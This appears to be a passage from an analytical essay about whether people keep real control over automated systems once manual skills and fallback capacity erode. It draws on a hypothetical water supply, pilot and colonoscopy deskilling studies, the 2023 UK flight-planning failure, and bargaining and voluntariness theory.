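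The higher degrees matter for blame. To say that the region should have kept a crew, one has to show that keeping it was feasible and worth the money, and that people could have known this at the time. If an engineer warned the council in writing and the council ignored it, that looks like the third degree. If the software later failed in a way that nobody could have imagined, the case is only second degree. Arthur thought the most common real case was roughly that people adopt a technology because it suits present conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adjusted to it.

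### How automation removes the alternative

Typists could always go on typing while they argued about keyboards. With automation, the alternative itself wears away, through at least five processes.

The most obvious reason is that skilled staff leave, and those who stay on as supervisors get less practice (researchers have measured how much skill people lose this way). Replacing the staff who leave is hard because new operators need somebody to learn from. David noticed a related problem in typing. Businesses had little reason to pay for training that employees could take to another firm, and he points out that the wartime Navy, not an ordinary employer, tried retraining typists. A town that trains pump operators also risks losing them to its neighbours, so each town would like a pool of trained operators to exist but would rather another town paid for it.

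Then people remove the manual equipment, which makes it more expensive to go back. Suppose the contractor raises its fee, so that automation costs a town 6 a year, while working by hand with the old valves would cost 5. A town that still has its valves can go back and save 1. A town that scrapped them must also buy new ones, which might add 3 a year over their lifetime and bring the cost of manual operation to 8, so it stays automated and pays the higher fee. Liebowitz and Margolis describe firms that keep an inferior technology because running it costs less than buying and running a better one. They class this as first-degree path dependence, and they are right that the town is making no mistake. But the contractor can also work out that manual operation would cost the town 8, and it may raise its fee again.

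Changes in record-keeping also make it harder to return to manual operation. Anyone with a torch can read a paper map of the pipes. Its replacement may be a database that identifies each valve by a twelve-digit code and opens only in the contractor's program on a computer with power. The new records are usually better for the people and software using them every day, but they are no use to a volunteer in a field who needs to know which of three identical covers hides the valve, and that it turns the opposite way from usual. Some of what the operators knew may never have been written down, because nobody needed it in writing while they worked there.

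In the fourth process, automation increases the number of tasks until there are too few workers to do them by hand, even if nobody forgets how. Suppose the supply once needed 1,000 control tasks an hour, such as opening a valve or changing a dose, and a worker could do 10 an hour, so 100 workers could run it. Automation makes such tasks take very little effort, so engineers add more of them, such as controlling pressure in smaller zones and making constant small adjustments to save electricity. The supply now uses 50,000 tasks an hour. Doing them all by hand would take 5,000 workers. If the region can train 200 a year, it needs 25 years, assuming nobody leaves. If 5 per cent of the staff left each year, the workforce would level off at 4,000.

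The fallback ratio is the output that people can sustain by hand divided by normal automated output. Before the growth, a hundred workers gave the region a fallback ratio of 100 per cent. Even if all hundred are still there, with their skills and tools intact, the ratio is now 2 per cent. Inspectors who checked only whether the region had kept its crew would miss this drop.

Doing only 2 per cent of the tasks by hand may still be very useful, because a manual supply doesn't have to match the automated one. The original 1,000 tasks were once enough to supply people with water, and they might be again if the population hasn't grown much, though with worse pressure and higher electricity bills. But if engineers have rebuilt the network to depend on constant adjustment, with narrower pipes and smaller tanks, doing so few tasks may deliver no water.

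The fifth process happens outside the water supply, as other services come to rely on the way it now runs. A hospital removes its rooftop tank because the taps never run dry. The software that runs the electricity supply comes to depend on the pumps switching off for a few minutes whenever demand peaks, which no crew working by hand could do on time. These changes don't affect the crew, but they do affect what it would have to achieve. Taking two days to restore the water was once a nuisance, but may now be too slow for the hospital.

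Economic historians have studied this problem in railways. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway the more of its neighbours use it, and a line that changed its gauge alone would cut itself off from their trains. Arthur lists Britain's excessively narrow gauge among his cases of lock-in and quotes Thorstein Veblen, who in 1915 mocked the "silly little bobtail carriages" that British goods traffic still used. Veblen conceded that they had been good enough in their time.

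These processes differ in how hard they are to reverse. The water officials can buy valves fairly quickly if someone still makes them, and a clerk could print the maps. Building up an experienced crew takes years, unless a neighbour can lend one. To reduce the number of tasks, the officials would have to rebuild the network or accept a poorer service. To undo other services' reliance, they would need the cooperation of organisations they don't run.

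### Why skill might return more slowly than it goes

One recent preprint tries to put the loss of skill into equations. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, write about people who hand over cognitive work to AI, though they say their framework applies to any technology that substitutes for human capability. They use two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to the machine:

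dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, the α term is learning. It grows with the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D, and with the skill they already have, H, but slows as they approach full capability. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents things that let people relearn from almost nothing, such as schools and training programmes. The β term is forgetting, which speeds up as delegation increases. In the second equation, people delegate more when the machine's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others delegate (D̄ is the average delegation in the population).

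When K is below 1, the equations have two stable end points. At one, people have full capability and delegate nothing, and at the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. A population near either end point tends to stay there, much as Arthur's towns stay with a technology once it is far enough ahead.

The "paradox" in the title is that a better machine can leave its users far less capable. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, running the simulation 50 times for each value of K. When K was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. Capability was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90, and 0.045 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about K = 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. With other parameter values, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

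With the two equations alone, full capability stays stable until K reaches 1. In the simulation, random fluctuations push people over the boundary between the two end points earlier. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends partly on how much randomness the simulation contains, and it would be a mistake to read it as a safety limit for a real machine.

The slow recovery follows from the equations. People lose skill when they stop practising, but regaining it takes both practice and some existing skill, so when capability (H) is close to zero they learn very slowly even with the machine gone. At the paper's baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a fully capable population that delegates everything starts losing capability at 0.03 per time unit. A population with no capability that takes all the work back starts regaining it at 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per time unit, sixty times slower.

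However, recovery speeds up as it goes, and the paper's supplement exaggerates how long it takes. Solving the first equation with those values gives about 23 time units to lose half of full capability and about 92 to get from nothing back to half. The supplement gives about 2,000 units for recovery, which is 1 divided by the starting rate of 0.0005 and so ignores the acceleration. The main text gives a more reasonable 77.8 units, which matches the equation if capability starts at 1 per cent instead of zero.

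Park and colleagues' baseline values don't support their further claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. After ten units of time under complete delegation, a fully capable population would still be at 0.74, and it would need about 37 more units to climb back to 0.95. If a unit is a year, recovery would take less than four decades. That is still far longer than the region's tanks would last, so the equations do support the worry about slow recovery.

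In the model, several things make it easier to return to manual operation. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 in the main text's calculation cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.0, so good manuals and a surviving training school could matter a great deal. With K at 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without the machine raises their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Breakdowns also help. Final capability is 0.127 with a machine that never fails and 0.346 with one that is unavailable a quarter of the time. If that is right, people may be least able to replace a system with their own work when it is very reliable.

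The forgetting rates are loosely based on data. Park and colleagues took published findings on students, doctors, drivers who use satellite navigation and airline pilots, and calculated the value of β that would produce each group's decline. Because they had one decline for each group and one number to adjust, a good fit was almost guaranteed, and they acknowledge that the fit has no degrees of freedom. For the pilots, they treated 38 per cent failing certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of skill, which is a rough substitution.

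Park and colleagues' larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the first equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation across 102 data points. Two simpler models fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters. Many other things happened to schools in those two decades, and they say the test can't establish that technology caused the decline. It also doesn't test the threshold, because it takes delegation as given and never uses the second equation.

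They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact." The most useful test for the region would be to take the machine away and time how long people need to relearn the work. Simpler models of forgetting predict that skill returns steadily once the machine is gone, while theirs predicts that a population below a certain level barely improves for a long time.

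## What happens when automation stops and people must take over?

It would be reckless to remove automation from a whole region to see how fast people relearn the work, but there are smaller cases to learn from. Researchers have asked airline pilots to fly without their computers for part of a day, and have compared doctors' work before and after their clinics introduced an AI system. In August 2023, a British air traffic computer automatically shut down without warning, and staff had to enter flight plans by hand.

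### The operator who is left over

The best-known account of why such takeovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She described how designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest. In many plants, that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operators whom the designers thought too unreliable for routine work must then handle emergencies, without the practice that routine work would have given them.

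She drew on studies of people changing the output of an industrial process. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to turn a control and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. If the region's officials persuaded a retired operator to return to the pumps, that operator might close a valve too far, see the pressure drop, and be unable to tell whether the valve or a burst main had caused it.

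Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge points out that people recall best what they use often, and that they come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. If a region plans to keep a reserve crew at home, the crew will arrive in the middle of an emergency without that time, even if its members have kept up their skills.

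Keeping the crew in the control room to watch the system is unreliable, because even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when pumps work harder and harder to hold the pressure steady against a growing leak. If engineers installed the computer because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody in the room can check its decisions as it makes them.

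Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She uses this example to show how much skill matters to people. The operators were also getting practice, though the managers presumably saw this as indiscipline.

She doesn't want people to take over everything. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, she would have it stop automatically, which suits a plant that is safe when switched off. Some failures, for instance in certain nuclear reactors, happen within seconds and require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant. The hard cases are those, like the region's water, where the process has to continue and people have some time to take over.

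Bainbridge's paper is an argument with no new measurements, and she words its most important claim for this question cautiously. She writes that there was "some concern" that automated plants depended on the skills of monitors who had once worked by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. She also suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to step in. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' model, human capability ends up lowest when the machine never fails.

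### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Airline flying is a good test of these claims because pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from an experiment published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

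Modern airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time but leave much of the work to computers. Casner and colleagues recruited sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Each spent about five hours on a series of simulated flights at a NASA research centre. A second pilot sat beside them, carried out routine tasks on request and offered no advice.

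The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which control movements to make. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

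The pilots did much worse at navigation. Normally a flight computer follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The experimenters took this away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon, which they had all learned in their early training but no longer practised. Only one pilot made no errors. Seven were wrong by about three nautical miles about where to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

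The pilots had lost track of what came next. Four read a new altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. They had not forgotten how to use the equipment, since fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly.

The experimenters also made three instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. In one test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All sixteen pilots remarked that something was odd, and fifteen eventually diagnosed the problem. But fifteen also followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn them that the aircraft was close to a stall, when the wings no longer give enough lift. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots went on to set off the warning at least four times, one of them thirteen times.

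These results support Bainbridge on mental skills, though hand skills seem to last better than she feared. But the experiment shows only how well the pilots did that day, not how much skill they had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier and there was no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying by beacon. Three of the sixteen also didn't report much early training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, so some may never have been good at it. Also, the other pilot would have spoken up on a real flight.

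Casner and colleagues have some evidence about the cause. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the differences in errors between pilots. The correlation with stall warnings was higher, at 0.76. They suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow the route while the computer flies it, but lose it if they daydream. That is plausible, but with sixteen people it is hard to rule out that some pilots concentrate badly whether or not a computer is flying.

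If skill at the pumps fades in the same pattern, the region's operators would lose the ability to work out which valve to turn, in what order, and whether the reading that prompted the decision is false before they lost the ability to turn the valve wheel. Few other people could make those judgments for them, though almost any fit adult could turn the wheel.

### Doctors who had got used to help

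The most widely discussed recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another's work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate goes with fewer cancers later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

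*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the same doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The nineteen doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

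A comparison of two periods can't easily separate changes in the doctors from other changes over the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming the AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations.

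One large change of this kind came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if doctors were as good at spotting them as before. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they accept that the increase in patients may have distorted the result.

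The detection rate in procedures done with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the 28.4 per cent that doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already worsened through using AI. That could be right, but a change in the patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, and the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent is small enough to be chance.

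The researchers argue that the doctors wouldn't have declined by themselves, because people with so much experience are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, three months of occasional help is unlikely to have erased skills built up over decades. Their explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not looking as hard, and a reprimand from a colleague might help more than a training course. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure was also practically the same in both periods.

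A trial from Norway, published in June 2026, found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

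| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. (Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so this is not a quarrel between rival camps.)

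Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI.

Their data don't rule out a decline, though. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The count also included only growths of 5 millimetres or more, so it would not show a decline if doctors who get used to AI mainly start missing very small ones.

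Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. They compared 4,712 patients over three years at one centre with AI in half its examination rooms. The study included 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Those who had started with high detection rates kept improving even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors can get better through ordinary practice in three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that this makes any effect of the AI hard to isolate. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group say that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method for definitive conclusions.

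The evidence that AI has lastingly damaged doctors' skill in colonoscopy is weak at present. Even if it were strong, we could infer little from it about the region, because these doctors still steered the camera and studied the screen in every procedure, with or without AI, while the region's last operators left and stopped doing the work.

### Seven keyboards

On 28 August 2023, people had to take over when a computer failed at NATS (En Route), which runs air traffic services in UK airspace. The computer turns airlines' flight plans into the details that controllers see at their workstations. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

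The software was searching for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It tried two waypoints and correctly rejected both, because they were not in the airline's filed plan. Next it tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The filed plan did contain that code, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep bad information away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and also disconnected itself. The whole sequence took about twenty seconds.

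After that, staff had to type the plans in and could enter about 60 an hour. The computer typically handles 700 to 800 in a busy hour and about 900 at peak periods. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this. A second centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff had learned only to make minor edits and could not enter a whole plan.

People at Swanwick could process flight plans by hand because the computer rejects a small number in normal running, and trained staff correct these at terminals. Nobody had sized that team to replace the computer. Seven terminals processing a total of 60 plans an hour handle between eight and nine each. At that rate, 800 plans an hour would take 94 terminals, with a trained person at each, and on nearly every day of the year almost all of those people would have nothing to type.

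The review's panel found no report of a safety incident caused directly by the failure, and it praised the staff for keeping flights safe. But staff could do this only by reducing traffic. Specialists at NATS and at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, held back departures from airports in and around Europe until the traffic was light enough to handle. They could not hold back aircraft that were already in the air.

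The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days. The panel put the airlines' losses at about £65 million and the total cost at perhaps £75 million to £100 million.

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why disruption outlasts the stoppage that causes it. Let D be the number of plans arriving each hour, M the number people can enter by hand, and C the number the computer can handle once it is working again. If every plan waits its turn, then

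time to clear the backlog = length of the stoppage × (D − M) / (C − D)

Suppose 700 flight plans arrive each hour (D), staff can type 60 (M), and the repaired computer can process 900 (C). Each hour of typing leaves 640 plans waiting. The repaired computer can clear only 200 of these an hour while handling new plans, so it needs 3.2 hours to make up for each hour lost. Doubling the number of typists would reduce this only to 2.9 hours. Halving the traffic during the stoppage would reduce it to 1.45 hours, even if traffic then returned to its old level. In practice, airlines cancel flights instead of letting them queue, which leaves passengers waiting.

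### How much could people do?

The fallback ratio is manual output divided by normal automated output, and it lets us compare these cases. The medical and aviation entries fit this definition only loosely, because in those cases the machine assists a person who would be present anyway.

| Task | By hand | With the machine | Fallback ratio | What people relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering UK flight plans | 60 an hour | 700 to 900 an hour | 7 to 9% | Staff and terminals kept for correcting rejected plans |
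| Holding assigned speeds on arrival, 747 pilots | 41 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 93% | Thorough early training, though little recent practice |
| Finding adenomas, Polish doctors | 22.4% of patients | 25.3% of patients | 88% | Long experience and continued unaided work |
| Finding larger polyps, experienced Norwegian doctors | 27.2% of patients | 26.7% of patients | 102% | Long experience |
| Finding larger polyps, less experienced Norwegian doctors | 36.3% of patients | 39.5% of patients | 92% | At least 100 colonoscopies before the trial |

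The Polish entry shows how the ratio can mislead. The doctors' unaided rate was 88 per cent of their rate with AI, but only 79 per cent of what it had been before the AI came. The ratio understates this decline because the rate with AI was also lower than the doctors' old unaided rate. Anyone using the ratio to inspect a water supply would also need a record of what the crew could do in earlier years.

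The pilots averaged 93 per cent on routine tasks, but those tasks are not what makes a takeover dangerous. The same pilots repeatedly came close to stalling when the airspeed readings failed. The share of tasks done correctly is a poor guide to safety when one mistake can kill everybody on board.

A low ratio may be enough if people can choose what to give up. Suppose residents normally use 150 litres of water a day each, and a crew could deliver 7.5 per cent of that. Everyone would get about 11 litres, enough for drinking and cooking but with very little left for washing. That would be miserable, but officials who could promise it could shut down a poisoned supply. Airline passengers can't each take part of a flight, so air traffic staff had to decide who travelled and who didn't.

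The British case was also only a partial return to manual work, because staff typed the plans into another computer system that was still running, and controllers kept working with it. The fallback ratio of seven to nine per cent therefore applies to losing one step in a chain while the rest still works. If that other system had stopped too, the seven terminals would have been useless. In the region, everything stops at once, including the electricity that any surviving terminal would need.

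The shutdown was also unplanned, which makes the figures harder to apply to officials who switch a system off on purpose. They could choose a quiet winter night, call in extra staff and warn the public, so they might do better than 60 plans an hour suggests. But they might also need to keep the system off for months while someone rewrote it. The ratio is supposed to measure what people can sustain, and a team that copes for a day by working flat out may not manage a week.

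### People who never learned

Everyone in the table had learned the work before having to take it over. The sixteen pilots all reported considerable early training in flying on basic instruments and navigating by beacon. Every Polish doctor had practiced medicine for decades or done thousands of procedures, and most had done both. Even the doctors Pedersen and colleagues called inexperienced had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial started.

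Casner and colleagues found that pilots retain hand-flying skills they have once mastered, but warn that this finding may no longer apply if training schools put less emphasis on those skills. A pilot who had only ever supervised an autopilot would have no such skills to retain. Bainbridge raised this worry about the second generation of operators. Thirty years later, Casner and colleagues were still testing pilots who, at least in their training, belonged to the first.

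A region that has gone a generation without manual operation would probably do worse than the results in the table. Its workers would never have done the job, their teachers would have left it long ago, and engineers would have rebuilt the network for automated operation. However, the workers would at least know that they were beginners, whereas some of the pilots noticed a faulty altimeter, said so, and followed it anyway.

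## Does a switch that costs too much to use still give control?

A crew of beginners would deliver little water, so the officials have good reason to leave the switch alone even when the software goes wrong. If they would never press it, they fail Frankfurt's test, because his driver has to be ready to act. But the contractor can't be sure what they would do, and may behave better as a result. The switch could therefore still help the officials in negotiations even when it is no longer much use in an emergency.

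### Power over whom?

The argument that dependence undermines control has a well-known version in sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objects to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He says that A depends on B more, the more A wants something that B can provide or withhold. A depends on B less if A can get it elsewhere, taking into account what that would cost. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. Emerson's main premise is that the two are equal:

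power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with and take turns as equals. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates now depends less on the first, and he expects that child to get their way more and more often, perhaps without either of the original pair understanding why.

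The contractor that owns and runs the region's software is like the child with two playmates. Residents badly want water and can't get it elsewhere, so the contractor could push through a higher fee against strong resistance. The officials have some power in return, because the contractor wants to be paid. But if it has forty other customers, it can do without the region more easily than the region can do without water. The officials' bargaining position got worse when the last operators retired, even if the contract stayed the same.

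Emerson derives four ways for the weaker side to make such a relation more equal. The region could want less from the contractor by saving water, or find another source of help by training a crew. It could also give the contractor more reason to value the relation by offering a prestigious project, or deny it alternatives by joining the contractor's other customers and negotiating as one.

He distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, where the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Officials who convince themselves that the hilly district never needed better pressure may feel relieved, but they are just as exposed to the contractor's next demand.

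Emerson assumes the equation without proving it, and he doesn't specify how the two causes of dependence combine. He briefly reports experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them. These results support the general idea in small groups, but a water board couldn't use them to work out how much a reserve crew would improve its position.

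The theory also doesn't cover the software itself. Emerson describes relations between people or groups, where power shows only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. The pump software can't notice that the region has lost its crew and demand something in return for staying on. However much people depend on it, it has no power over them in Emerson's sense, so the manifesto's step from "people would not dare" to "the machines are in control" fails here.

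A system without aims can't make concessions either, so its lack of aims is less reassuring than it sounds. If the contractor goes too far, the officials can offer it a deal, but a bad line of code will keep overdosing the water until somebody corrects it or stops the pumps.

### What a stop costs

When the software goes wrong, the officials could follow a simple rule: stop it only if the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose the service is worth 100 a day and a replacement takes 30 days to install. In the meantime, people working by hand supply a share f of normal output, which is the fallback ratio. Then

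cost of stopping = 100 × 30 × (1 − f)

The loss from stopping is 1,200 if manual operation supplies 60 per cent, and 2,700 if it supplies 10 per cent. The officials should compare that loss with the harm they expect over the same 30 days, because after that they can move to the replacement anyway.

Suppose the expected harm is 2,000. A region that can supply 60 per cent by hand stops the system, while a region that can supply only 10 per cent leaves it running and accepts the harm, even if the two have identical switches and faults. Under this rule, a switch protects people only from harms worse than the outage it causes, and the size of that outage depends on how much the crew can supply by hand.

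The crew also affects how sure officials need to be of a fault before they stop the system. A fault often begins as an odd reading that may mean nothing. If a real fault would do 10,000 worth of harm within the 30 days, the region with the better crew should stop the system once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 12 per cent. The other region should wait until the chance is above 27 per cent, and the water may get worse while it waits.

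The same figures can be used to measure dependence in Emerson's sense. If the contractor withdrew its software, the first region would lose 40 a day until the replacement arrived, and the second would lose 90. Each region would be better off paying any extra daily charge below its own loss than going without the service. A contractor that knows how good each crew is can therefore threaten to withdraw and demand an extra charge from the second region more than twice as large as from the first.

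### When lives depend on the service

The calculation assumes that each unit of lost service is equally bad. Ten days without water counts as a loss of 1,000, and so does twenty days at half the normal supply. But people can get through twenty days at half supply by washing less and not watering their gardens, whereas many would die within ten days without any water.

Adding up losses in this way also hides important differences between crews. If the normal supply is 150 litres a day per person, a crew that can deliver 10 per cent gives everyone 15 litres, and a crew that can deliver 2 per cent gives everyone 3. By the formula, the loss from stopping is 2,700 with the better crew and 2,940 with the worse one, only 9 per cent more. But 15 litres is enough for drinking and cooking, while 3 litres may not be enough even for drinking in hot weather. Raising the fallback ratio from 2 to 10 per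 cent could save many lives, while raising it from 52 to 60 per cent would mostly reduce inconvenience, yet both changes reduce the calculated loss by 240.

The officials could count expected deaths instead. If the poisoned water would kill fifty people and the outage would kill twenty, they should probably stop the pumps. But they would have to estimate both numbers in a hurry, and the outage might not end on day 30, since the pumps may not restart without electricity. They also have a personal reason to wait too long, because everyone would know who caused the twenty deaths, while it might take years to trace the fifty to anybody's decision.

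### Threats nobody wants to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* how a threat can work even if the person making it would hate to carry it out. His example is a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The strike would hurt the union too, but if the employer believes the threat, there is no strike. Schelling adds that the threatened damage doesn't have to be greater for the other side, since a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one.

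The officials might keep the contractor's fee down by threatening to shut off the whole supply, even if carrying out the threat would be foolish. But the contractor can also compare the costs. If a higher fee would cost the region 20 a day and a shutdown would cost it 90, the contractor has little reason to believe the threat.

Schelling's remedy is for people to bind themselves. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can now see that the buyer would lose by paying, say, $17,000.

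Similarly, the council could pass a law that shuts down the software automatically if the fee exceeds a limit. Schelling recommends leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because the other side will notice any loophole. But risking everybody's water over a fee would be reckless. If the contractor misread the law or didn't believe it, the region would have an outage that neither side wanted. Schelling warns that both sides may then want to undo the commitment but be unable to agree on how.

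Schelling more safely suggests splitting a large threat into small ones. A country receiving foreign aid may not believe that the donor will end the whole programme, because that would obviously hurt both. It is more likely to believe that each small misuse of the money will bring a small cut, and if it doesn't, the first few cuts may convince it. He adds that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force.

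The officials could likewise withhold part of the fee for each breach, or take one district away from the contractor for a weekend. A crew that can supply only a tenth of the region's water might be able to supply one small district in full. Stopping the software there would then do little harm, so the contractor would have good reason to believe the officials would do it. But the officials would need pipes and controls that can separate the district from the rest of the region, which has only one switch for everything.

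With a single switch, only the contractor can proceed in small steps. Schelling notes that this works well against someone whose retaliation "comes only in the large economy size". Suppose the contractor raises its charge by 3 a day every few months. After ten increases, the region is paying 30 a day more, but the officials never had a grievance that seemed worth cutting off everybody's water.

None of this bargaining works on a faulty machine. Schelling remarks that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it, and a fault such as a cracked pipe can't respond to threats either. The threat may still help prevent faults, because a contractor that fears losing its contract may test its software more carefully. Once a fault has appeared, though, a bluff that would have frightened the contractor is useless, and the officials have to stop the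 system or live with the fault. A partial stop can still help, because it is less disruptive, so the officials can use it, and it may keep the fault from spreading.

### Is leaving it on a choice?

One could object that the officials are free to press the switch and decide not to, so the pumps keep running by their choice. But the philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free to act from acting voluntarily, as Colburn explains in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008). In her view, people are free to do something if nothing prevents them from doing it, but they act non-voluntarily if they do something because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being.

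In Olsaretti's example, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave, and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die in the desert. She is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city with a fence she can't get through, but she likes it there, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave.

Officials who leave the pumps on only because stopping them would be fatal are in Daisy's position. If their switch were broken but they were happy with the supply, they would be in Wendy's. On this view, a working switch is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to keep a system running voluntarily.

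This affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti (2008) holds that people are responsible for the bad consequences of a choice only if they made it voluntarily. If she is right, the contractor can't excuse a harmful fault by saying that the region could have switched the software off, because the residents did not voluntarily accept the risk if their only alternative was to go without water.

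Colburn adds that people's beliefs about their options matter. He imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded, when it is actually empty. She could have refused safely, but she acted non-voluntarily because she believed she had no acceptable alternative. The officials would be in Hilda's position if they thought stopping the system would kill people when a neighbouring region could supply enough water by tanker. They could gain a real choice just by learning this, even if the system stayed the same.

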